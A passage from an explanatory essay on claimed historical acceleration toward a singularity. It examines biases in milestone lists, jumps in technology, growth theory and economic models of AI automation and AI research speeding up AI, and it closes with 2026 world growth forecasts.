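| Korotayev, from Panov's list | 2018 | 2027 |
| Korotayev, from Modis's list | 2018 | 2029 |

Panov's list appears twice because he used a different method. He treated each gap as 2.67 times shorter than the one before and calculated when the gaps would shrink to zero. The choice of method moves the date by 23 years, a large difference for a near-term forecast.

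### Why recent events crowd together

People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past and divide it more finely. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made his own list of revolutions, with intervals that halve as they approach the present. He then suggested a reason to doubt the list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, where he asks whether people and history books give as much space to the period between two and four lifetimes ago as to the period between one and two. If so, important events will seem to accelerate exponentially to every generation.

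Modis's list seems to divide recent history more finely than earlier periods. A single milestone dated to about 1461 covers the printing press, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method, which historians spread over some two centuries. The twentieth century gets three milestones: one for modern physics, the car and the aeroplane, one for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and one for the internet and the genome. The list has no milestones between about 560 and 1461. If Modis had divided the early modern period as finely as the twentieth century, much of the acceleration between them would disappear.

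His more recent method partly builds the pattern in. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 128 events since the domestication of fire, sorted them into time bins that grow geometrically wider into the past, and merged each cluster into one of 14 milestones. A Stone Age bin can therefore hold inventions made 50,000 years apart, while modern inventions made 50 years apart fall into separate bins.

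Compilers also copy from each other's lists, which makes agreement between the lists less informative. One of the four main sets in Modis's 2025 collection comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and another from the chatbot ChatGPT, which learned from texts that include many such lists. Modis checked and edited ChatGPT's answers. He counts an event as "major" if it occurs at least twice in the collection, which favors events that compilers repeat from one another. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the specialists who suggested individual additions had seen his list first.

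### A list compiled in 1500

Suppose someone compiling a list of turning points chooses events so that each is half as far in the past as the one before. An event 1,000 years ago is then followed by one 500 years ago. The gap after any event is half its age, so the number of events per year is 2 divided by the age. This is Korotayev's equation, with C equal to 2 and T equal to the year the list is compiled. The values of C that he found correspond to lists in which each event is 1.95 or 2.13 times as old as the next.

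A well-informed historian could have drawn up such a list in 1500. The one below uses modern dates.

| Event | Date | Years before 1500 | Years until the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 9500 BCE | 11,000 | 6,200 |
| Writing | 3300 BCE | 4,800 | 2,100 |
| Spread of iron | 1200 BCE | 2,700 | 1,230 |
| Christianity | 30 CE | 1,470 | 592 |
| Islam | 622 | 878 | 466 |
| First European university | 1088 | 412 | 259 |
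| Black Death reaches Europe | 1347 | 153 | 103 |
| Printing press in Europe | 1450 | 50 | 42 |
| Columbus reaches the Americas | 1492 | 8 | – |

Fitting the same equation to these gaps gives a rate that becomes infinite in about 1542, with C close to 2.1, and accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the gaps. The calculated date is about four decades after the list was drawn up, much as 2029 is about three decades after Modis drew up his. The delay arises because a compiler cannot yet tell which events of the last few years will matter.

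Every such list depends on which events its compiler chooses, and the plausible choice in this example gives an excellent fit to a singularity that did not happen. A compiler in 2000 would probably drop the university and the plague and merge the printing press with Columbus, as Modis in effect did. That list would put the singularity in the twenty-first century.

The close fit is also less impressive than it sounds. Because the next event on a list is also in the past, the gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age. When the ages range from ten billion years to a few decades, gaps and ages are bound to be strongly correlated. In Modis's list, the gap between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens* is about 1.6 million years, 50% longer than Korotayev's equation predicts, but an error of that size hardly affects a correlation across nine orders of magnitude.

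Critics noticed the problem soon after Kurzweil's book appeared. The journalist Kevin Drum complained in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) that one of the charts stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended its line to his own time, and the singularity on the extended chart seems to be happening already. The writer Kevin Kelly reproduced Drum's chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near* and added that Benjamin Franklin's generation could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found a singularity then.

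Kelly's explanation is only partly right. He argued that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so the present always seems to be the steepest part. But the milestones follow a hyperbola, and a true hyperbola has the same end date no matter who draws it. His example works because the compiler's position in time determines which events are listed.

### What the defenders reply

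Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because one cannot extend a straight line when the time axis is logarithmic. He said the charts show only that acceleration has occurred. This is a fair answer to Drum, but it means the lists cannot be used for forecasting. It also does not address the bias in the choice of events, which affects evidence of past acceleration just as much.

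Korotayev's defence is stronger. He says he seriously doubted the lists himself, and objected to how their events were selected and dated, until he found that Panov and Modis had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Most of Panov's sources were Russian. The lists differ a good deal, especially between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, yet the equations fitted to them are almost the same.

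This rules out direct copying but not a shared bias. Both men compiled their lists within a few years of 2000, and both Russian and Western scholars know more about recent periods. If each compiler picks events that each roughly halve the remaining distance to the present, different events will give the same equation. A better test would compare lists compiled centuries apart by the same rules, but Adams's two dates are too far apart to help.

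Korotayev also notes that world population followed a similar hyperbola until about 1970, and that von Foerster and colleagues calculated that this curve would reach infinity in 2026. He cites Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew by about the same factor, roughly 2.5 to 2.8, between each successive pair of Panov's human-era revolutions. The population curve is evidence that human history accelerated, since population totals do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Fomin's result adds little support for the lists themselves, because if population follows a hyperbola that ends near the present, any list whose gaps shrink by a constant factor will show equal population growth between its events. Korotayev says that the near-identical dates involve a high degree of coincidence.

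He interprets the date as a turning point after which change slows down, rather than as an explosion, and thinks the slowdown began in the early 1970s. He presented the analysis again in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). Taken literally, his equation implies that the internet milestone of 1995 should be followed by others in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. This prediction can be checked, but the test is weak because someone determined to find four events could probably do so.

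Modis also expects a slowdown. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he notes that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he sees none. He prefers a bell-shaped curve, in which the complexity added by each milestone rises and then falls. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that his original series could equally well be the first half of such a process or the approach to a singularity.

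The latest version, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), counts AI as the fourteenth milestone, dated to 2023, and predicts the next in about 2050. Modis's fitted values would put the one after that around 2085. The peak in his curve depends almost entirely on the last few gaps, because all the milestones before the Renaissance fit an exponential. If he had dated AI to 2012, the gap after the internet would be 17 years instead of 28. The last point would be more than 50% above the top of his curve, and there would be no sign of a peak.

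### Rates measured over short spans

A different bias affects even careful measurements, which give higher rates of change over shorter periods. In 1981, the geologist Peter Sadler showed this for sediments. A flood can lay down a thick layer of mud in a day, but a million years also includes long pauses and erosion, so the average rate over that time is far lower. In 1983, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich found the same pattern in the evolution of animal bodies.

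Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, tested it on artefacts. He collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of objects such as arrowheads, cooking pots, clay pipes and houses. For each pair of dates he calculated

rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the two dates and Δt is the time between them. He found that the rate falls roughly in proportion to Δt^−0.6. Measuring over ten times as many years therefore makes the same kind of change look about four times slower.

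On his estimates, a typical dimension changes by 2.2% over one year and by 42% over a thousand years. If it grew by 2.2% every year, it would be billions of times larger after a thousand years. Real dimensions go up and down within the limits of what is useful, so much of the yearly change cancels out.

Measurement error has a similar effect. Suppose potters always make walls 10 millimetres thick, and archaeologists' averages are off by 2%. Two samples taken ten years apart would then show an apparent change of 0.2% a year, and two taken a thousand years apart would show 0.002% a year. Dividing a fixed error by the time between samples gives a hyperbola, whatever the true rate. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) argue in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales* that this explains most of the pattern in biology.

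To test this, they randomly shuffled the amounts of change in five biological datasets among the time intervals. The shuffled data looked almost the same as the real data. In the largest set, with 5,886 observations, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation, and models fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. Nearly all of the apparent relationship between rate and time therefore came from dividing by time.

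Older periods usually have fewer finds and less exact dates, partly because so many old sites have been lost, so archaeologists measure change over longer intervals. Change looks slower over longer intervals, and this alone can make history seem to accelerate. In Perreault's data, artefacts a hundred years old appear to change about three times as fast as artefacts ten thousand years old. Longer intervals would account for the whole difference if they grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in age. Perreault concludes that this effect explains at least part of the apparent speed-up. He analyses age and interval separately, so his results do not show whether any of the acceleration is real.

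The simplest correction is to compare rates over intervals of the same length. When the data do not allow it, researchers can estimate how rates fall with the interval and compare the fitted values at, say, a thousand years. O'Meara and Beaulieu instead model the observed rate as

rate = h/t + m × t + b

where t is the length of the interval. They remove h/t, the part that fixed errors would produce, and treat the rest as the true rate. In simulations with a lot of noise, however, the method sometimes found a trend when the true rate was constant.

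One of Perreault's comparisons still holds after the correction. Artefacts change nearly six times as fast as animal bodies over a thousand years, and about one and a half times as fast over one year. Modern culture may be less exceptional. Cosmos reports, in *Modern Culture Actually Isn't Evolving That Quickly*, that researchers found songs, novels, medical papers and car models change at about the same pace as animals. Perreault objected, in Inside Science, that the animals in that study live for about a year, and that a fair comparison would use species with generations as long as ours. Neither result shows whether culture is changing faster now than it used to.

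Population growth still rises when measured over equal intervals. On figures from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, world population grew by about 0.04% a year in the first millennium CE and about 0.3% a year in the second. Averaging over a thousand years hides most of the modern surge, yet the second rate is still seven times the first. The interval effect therefore matters most for finely recorded details, such as artefact sizes and short-lived booms, and cannot account for the acceleration that came with industrialisation.

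### Ten large jumps in technology

AI Impacts wanted to know how likely abrupt progress in AI might be. It first chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and then looked for dates when the record jumped, which avoided the problem of ranking events. It studied 37 trends and expressed the size of each jump as the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to reach the same level.

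For example, the tallest structures took about seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. If the earlier trend was linear, height had been rising by about a millimetre a year, and the pyramid was some 43,000 years ahead of the trend. If the trend was exponential, the pyramid was about 11,500 years ahead. The jump is enormous either way, but its size depends on the assumed trend.

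AI Impacts found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

| Event | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | tallest structure | 13 to 62.5 metres |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | largest ship | about five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | time to send a short message | over a week to less than a day |
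| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | time to send a short message | faster again, with a cable that lasted |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | about four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | far beyond earlier spans |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power relative to TNT | about 2 to 4,500 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | greatest altitude reached | about 1 to 25 miles |
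| Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 14 hours to 24 minutes between Moscow and New York |
| The ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | warmest superconductor | about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

Another five events were clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the estimated trend by at least ten years, but AI Impacts did not call them remarkable because the earlier trend was too uncertain.

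The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the best liners in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for the next sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When they could finally make the crossing, the record reflected all those gains in speed at once. Someone following the range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming.

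The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends mostly on the assumed trend. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the ship for a passenger trade with the Far East that never developed. Measured against a linear or exponential trend, it was about 400 years ahead. AI Impacts had no full series for the largest ships, so it used British warships, whose size had been growing roughly along a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Growth then stopped following the hyperbola, and no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

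These results do not show how often jumps occur in technology as a whole, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps and relied partly on suggestions of where to find them. Many of the suggested cases turned out to be gradual, and the group found some jumps where it had not expected them. Four of the ten events also involve ways of crossing the Atlantic. The study does show that large jumps happen and that they are uncommon even in a sample chosen partly to find them.

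AI Impacts also noticed that jumps often accompany changes in the growth rate. In 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The group considered this a quick observation that needed checking. The record temperature for superconductors kept rising after its jump, reaching about 125 kelvin by 1988. The Egyptian pyramids, by contrast, were a level shock, because nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

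### Steady improvement in costs

Researchers who measure cost instead of records find much smoother progress. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies, many of them chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. They used data up to earlier dates to forecast later costs, then measured the errors. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially.

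In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) applied a version of Moore's law with random shocks to 53 technologies. In the model, costs fall by an average percentage each year, plus or minus a lasting shock. The model describes the forecasting errors well, and the shocks are usually modest compared with decades of steady decline.

The two kinds of study are compatible. Cost data on a product start only once someone makes and sells it, so they omit the moment it first did something no earlier product could. Records such as altitude or speed include that moment but not cost. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge jump for short messages, taking 16 hours to send one of 98 words, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

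### From one technology to the whole economy

The effect of a better technology on total output depends roughly on how much people spend on it. If a technology accounts for 1% of all spending and its cost halves overnight, the economy can produce the same output with about 0.5% fewer resources, a level shock of about the same size. The Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern* had even less effect, because the gun had little military use and the ship lost money.

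An economy can grow smoothly even if every technology in it improves in jumps. Suppose there are a thousand technologies, each with 0.1% of spending, whose costs halve at random about once in 50 years. On average, twenty of them halve each year and together add about 1% to output. Because the jumps are independent, they mostly average out, and growth typically stays between 0.8% and 1.2% a year. Sudden progress in single technologies is therefore compatible with both a smooth and an abrupt economic history.

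A jump matters more if it makes many other activities more productive, or if people start using the technology for a much larger share of their work. Even then, the economy may respond slowly. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the largest step up in American productivity came around 1930, after factories had reorganised around electric motors.

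## What growth theory says about acceleration, its end and AI

Historical records show that growth sped up and then levelled off, but they don't explain why. The best-known theory attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop between people and ideas, and the levelling off to a break in that loop. If machines could replace people in the loop, the same theory implies that growth would accelerate again.

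### More people, more ideas

The economist Simon Kuznets, whom Roodman cites, pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries everyone can use. Kremer combined this with the Malthusian assumption that technology limits the size of the population. In the resulting feedback loop, people have ideas that raise output, and the extra output feeds more people, who have more ideas.

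A small model shows when this loop accelerates. Let P be population and A the level of technology. As in the model of English wages, crowding lowers income:

output per person = A / P^k

The exponent k, which was about 0.7 in England, measures the strength of crowding. In a Malthusian economy, income stays at subsistence, so population grows until it has absorbed each improvement in technology. With k = 0.7, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 1.4% more people.

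For the production of ideas, economists usually follow a form that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = c × P^λ × A^φ

Here c is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. λ is lower if people duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects new discoveries. If φ is 1, a constant number of people improve technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, they improve it by the same absolute amount every year, as in Philippon's additive growth. If φ is negative, that amount shrinks as technology improves. Economists who say that ideas are getting harder to find usually mean that φ is well below 1.

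Together, the equations make the growth rate of population proportional to P^B, where

B = λ − k × (1 − φ)

This is the scale exponent of the fitted curves, so growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than k × (1 − φ). The table uses λ = 1 and k = 0.7.

| φ | Scale exponent B | Effect of doubling the population on its growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | doubles |
| 0 | 0.3 | rises by 23% |
| −0.43 | 0 | no change |
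| −2 | −1.1 | falls by 53% |

The first row shows Kremer's prediction that growth is proportional to population. The last row uses the value that *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes from research on the modern American economy. At that value, the Malthusian loop would have slowed down. Roodman's estimate of B for population, 0.56, implies a φ of about 0.4. If both estimates are roughly right, ideas now get harder to find faster than they used to, so the strength of the old loop is a poor guide to the strength of a new one.

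### Regions cut off by the sea

Population and technology affect each other, so it is hard to show that larger populations cause more innovation. Kremer looked for a case in which regions could not share ideas. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes him on the "natural experiment" that began about 12,000 years ago, when the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia. If people are the source of ideas, the regions with more people should have advanced further by 1500.

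The ranking does follow size. The Old World had the most land and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia, populated by hunter-gatherers, came next. Tasmania, which is slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. In *More people, more ideas*, Collins quotes Kremer's account of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, at about 680 square kilometres. Its population died out about 4,000 years after the rising sea isolated the island.

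This suggests that population size affects technology, but the evidence comes from only five places, which also differed in climate and native plants and animals. Good farmland could have produced both a large population and advanced technology. The comparison also ranks levels of technology at one date, so it cannot show whether innovation rises in proportion to population or only when population passes a threshold.

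Tasmania may not even illustrate Kremer's mechanism, in which small populations invent slowly. According to Henrich (2004), people walked there over a land bridge about 34,000 years ago. A summary of his argument, quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012), says the settlers arrived with sophisticated skills and later lost them. Henrich concluded that at some point the population became too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next. The population figures are also weak, since the summary gives about 4,000 people in the eighteenth century, while colonial writers' estimates ranged from 2,000 to 20,000.

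### How the loop broke

As countries became richer, death rates fell and then birth rates fell too, until higher incomes no longer meant more children. Davidson dates this demographic transition to around 1880 and argues that it broke the loop, because ideas still raised output but output no longer raised population. Growth in the leading economies then stopped accelerating.

With the loop broken, technology grows at a constant rate only if research effort does:

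growth of technology = λ × growth of research effort / (1 − φ)

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, technology grows a third as fast as research effort, so 1% growth in technology requires 3% more research every year. If research effort stopped growing, technology growth would fall from 1% to 0.5% after 33 years and to 0.25% after a century. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because growth comes from innovation but its long-run rate depends on population growth. World population growth is slowing, so Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible if AI does not replace researchers.

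The theory explains the end of acceleration better than it explains the steady growth since. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth of output per person hardly changed. Research effort could have kept growing because a rising share of people became researchers, in America and elsewhere. But that share cannot rise forever, and the theory does not require it to have risen at just the pace that kept growth steady.

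Roodman makes a more general objection. Suppose that every input to production, including technology, grows because people reinvest part of output in it. Growth then accelerates if a 1% rise in all the inputs raises the yearly additions to them by more than 1%, and fades if the additions rise by less. It is steady only if they rise by exactly 1%, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Standard models avoid the problem by assuming that one input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. In Solow's model this input is technology, and in Jones's it is population.

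He adds that falling returns to research do not rule out acceleration. If doubling capital and labour doubles output, then doubling technology as well more than doubles it, and this gain can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. These are good reasons to distrust any theory that makes steady growth seem inevitable, but weak reasons to expect acceleration, because the argument applies only when all the important inputs respond to output. Population has not done so since the demographic transition.

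### Theories with a change of regime

Some economists explain the Industrial Revolution as a switch between two ways of producing goods. In "Malthus to Solow" (2002), Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott model an economy with one technique that needs land and another that needs only labour and capital. Both improve at fixed rates, but at first the second is so unproductive that nobody uses it. If it starts at half the productivity of the first and its relative productivity grows by 1% a year, it catches up after 70 years. People then adopt it, land stops limiting output, and income per person starts to rise. The change looks abrupt even though technology has improved steadily.

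Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory (2000) explains both the take-off and the fall in births. A larger population gradually speeds up innovation. Once technology is changing fast enough, education becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Educated people innovate faster, which raises the value of education further. Roodman calls it perhaps the most comprehensive of these theories. Luck plays a larger role in others, such as a 1990 model by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura. Roodman notes that this model has a low-income and a high-income equilibrium, so luck helps determine which one a society reaches.

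| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and population loop | growth rising with population long before industry | a much larger population with no faster innovation |
| Hansen and Prescott | land's share of income falling as growth rises | sustained growth while production still depends on land |
| Galor and Weil | returns to education and schooling rising before births fall | births falling where education brings no extra income |

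The English record only partly supports each theory. The falling importance of land after 1760 fits Hansen and Prescott, but productivity had been growing since about 1600, when nearly all energy still came from the land. Births fell in the late nineteenth century as schooling spread, which fits Galor and Weil, but industrial growth was already several generations old by then. In his 1999 study of whether an industrial revolution was inevitable, Jones found that the most important factors were the feedback loop between people and ideas, and better institutions for innovation, so even a model built around the loop needed a separate historical change to match the take-off.

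Forecasts depend on which theory is right. If the old loop caused the acceleration, restoring it should make growth accelerate again. If the Industrial Revolution was a switch to a technique that did not need land, the next transition requires another such switch, and the date of the first is little help in predicting the date of the second. AI that replaces labour could count as restoring the loop or as a new switch.

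### Machines in place of people

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop if it can do the work of both ordinary workers and researchers. More output would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and therefore more output. Unlike a human population, the number of AI systems would grow as fast as people chose to invest in them.

The effect also appears in models designed for modern, steady growth. In an ordinary economy, extra machines eventually add little because there are too few people to use them. If machines do all the work, output is simply A × K, where K is the amount of capital, and capital grows at

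investment share × A − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output. Technology, A, measured as annual output per unit of capital, is then 0.4, and capital grows by 3% a year. If A doubles, capital grows by 11% a year. Any lasting improvement in technology therefore raises the growth rate, not just the level of output.

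This acceleration can be slow. Suppose research receives a fixed share of output, φ is −2 and technology initially grows by 1.5% a year. Output growth then starts at 4.5% a year and takes nearly 50 years to reach 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. A higher investment share or better returns to research would shorten this time considerably. Full automation completes the feedback loop between output and technology, but these other quantities determine whether growth would accelerate fast enough to feel like an explosion to people living through it.

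Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, describes three ways AI could make growth about ten times faster than today's. An AI workforce could restore increasing returns, it could expand very quickly, or automation could cause a huge one-time rise in output in a short period. They consider nine counterarguments and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence is not justified.

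### Tasks that stay slow

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the main objection in an influential paper on AI and growth. They described the economy as a set of tasks and showed that the tasks machines cannot do may limit total output. They also accepted that growth could explode if AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas.

The strength of this effect depends on how easily an economy can replace one task with another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. A restaurant with an unlimited supply of free food still needs someone to cook and serve it. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP:

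output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Automated tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour, one third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, if the cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP became unlimited and free, output would rise by only 19% (their paper gives 18%), and the rise would happen only once.

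The calculation leaves out what happens to workers whose tasks are automated. In a simple version where all workers are alike and can move freely into the remaining tasks, the gain rises from 19% to 78%. A one-time rise in the level of output can also bring explosive growth while it lasts. If automating 95% of tasks multiplied output by 20 over ten years, growth would average 35% a year before slowing again. The result depends heavily on σ, which economists have estimated from past changes in which no input became nearly infinitely abundant.

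Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation over time. In one version, machines throughout the economy keep improving relative to workers at 3.6 percentage points a year, the rate in American private business since 1950. In the other, they improve at 9.5 points a year, the rate in the computer industry. In both versions, automation produces more ideas, and those ideas speed up automation.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
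|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | explosion more than 75 years away | infinite income before 2060 |
| If people must always do some tasks | growth eventually falls to 0.5% | no infinite income |

In the private-business version, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. The futures with and without full automation look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell from growth figures which one we were in. In the computer version, income becomes infinite about 40 years after the start if machines can eventually do everything. Jones and Tonetti explain that the slow tasks hold back explosive growth until machines do them.

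The distant results are fragile. If the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth in the private-business version eventually settles at

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures the combined strength of the feedback. With their Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1%, the rate is 19% a year. With a Φ of 0.90 it would be 9%, and with a constant population it would be zero. Jones and Tonetti also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half as fast, the advantage of machines over workers in private business could be as low as 0.1 points a year. Their paper is preliminary, and they warn that the numbers may change.

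In *AI and Our Economic Future*, a less technical essay, Jones (2026) calls faster growth "distinctly possible" but expects slow tasks to delay it. He notes that each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Jones thinks growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the slow tasks.

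*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to this point. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the critic Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to happen much earlier than Jones does. The central disagreement is about how soon AI and robots could do the last human tasks. The history of automation is weak evidence on that, because no earlier machine could learn such a wide range of new tasks.

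### Physical and political limits

Physical limits restrict how long explosive growth could last more than whether it could start. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with output, it would equal that sunlight in about 33 years. Getting more output from each unit of energy would postpone the date. But mines, factories and power stations take years to build, which could keep growth below 30% long before energy ran out.

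Governments and local opposition could also slow it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that developers in America cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance. A country that restricted AI would give up a great deal of income if the technology worked as well as Davidson supposes, and rivals might not follow. These incentives weaken the objection, but governments could still care more about safety or public anger than about growth.

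### AI that improves AI

Recent models pay particular attention to AI research, because AI might automate that before it automates the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's equation for ideas to the efficiency of AI algorithms, which they measure by how little computing it takes to train a system of given ability. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating, without more people or computing, if

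return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, and estimate the last term at 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises effective research effort by at least 15%.

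They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point, using engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which probably exaggerate the benefit. On these figures the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. But the inputs are uncertain. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. A lower estimate of how much AI helps engineers would make it too weak again. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

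The loop could also weaken as it runs. Suppose training an AI system has two steps, each using half the computing. If AI eliminates the computing needed for one step but cannot improve the other, efficiency only doubles. Some algorithms may also work well only with more computing, in which case better ideas would be of little use until companies built more data centres. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that many researchers working at once may achieve less than a few working for longer. In Jones's equation, this means λ is below 1. If λ were 0.5, four times as many AI researchers would only double the rate of discovery.

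An acceleration in AI research would not necessarily accelerate growth in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving code that a computer can check quickly, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI could then improve very rapidly at mathematics and programming while GWP grew much as before.

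Other models include the money that AI earns. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separates three feedback loops that could start once AI automates AI research. It gives about a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements about whether each loop would be strong enough to sustain acceleration. They don't measure how fast it would run, and building chip factories takes far longer than changing software.

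Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model together how discoveries in one field affect research in others and how higher output affects research budgets. In a simple simulation that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, their model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if automation spreads fast enough.

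Jones and Tonetti's fastest version takes about 40 years to reach the same point, although both models contain a loop between output and ideas. Davidson and colleagues start after AI has automated software research, while Jones and Tonetti let machines take over tasks gradually. National accounts could eventually help to decide between the two models. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people remain essential for some tasks, the share of national income going to owners of capital eventually falls towards zero as more goes to the people doing those tasks. If machines can do everything, capital's share rises to 100%.

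## Whether present data show another transition beginning

If a transition to faster growth had already begun, world output would be one of the last measures to show it. In Hanson's account of past eras, the new sector grows fast for a long time while it is still too small to affect total output. A transition led by AI would probably appear first in the technology itself, then in investment and the sales of AI companies, then in the productivity of firms that use AI, and only later in world growth. Normal world growth is therefore only weak evidence that no transition has begun. Rapid progress in the technology and rising investment and sales are not strong evidence of a transition either, because a boom that later fades starts the same way.

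### Growth and productivity in late 2026

World growth is ordinary, and official forecasters expect it to stay that way. The table combines the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October forecasts, from Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), with the 4 December forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD figures come from Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) and, for the United States, from Bentzien's *OECD hebt Prognosen für Weltwirtschaftswachstum an* (2026).

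| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, IMF | 3.5% | 3.1% | 3.4% | – |
| World, OECD | – | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| United States, IMF | – | 2.3% | 2.3% | – |
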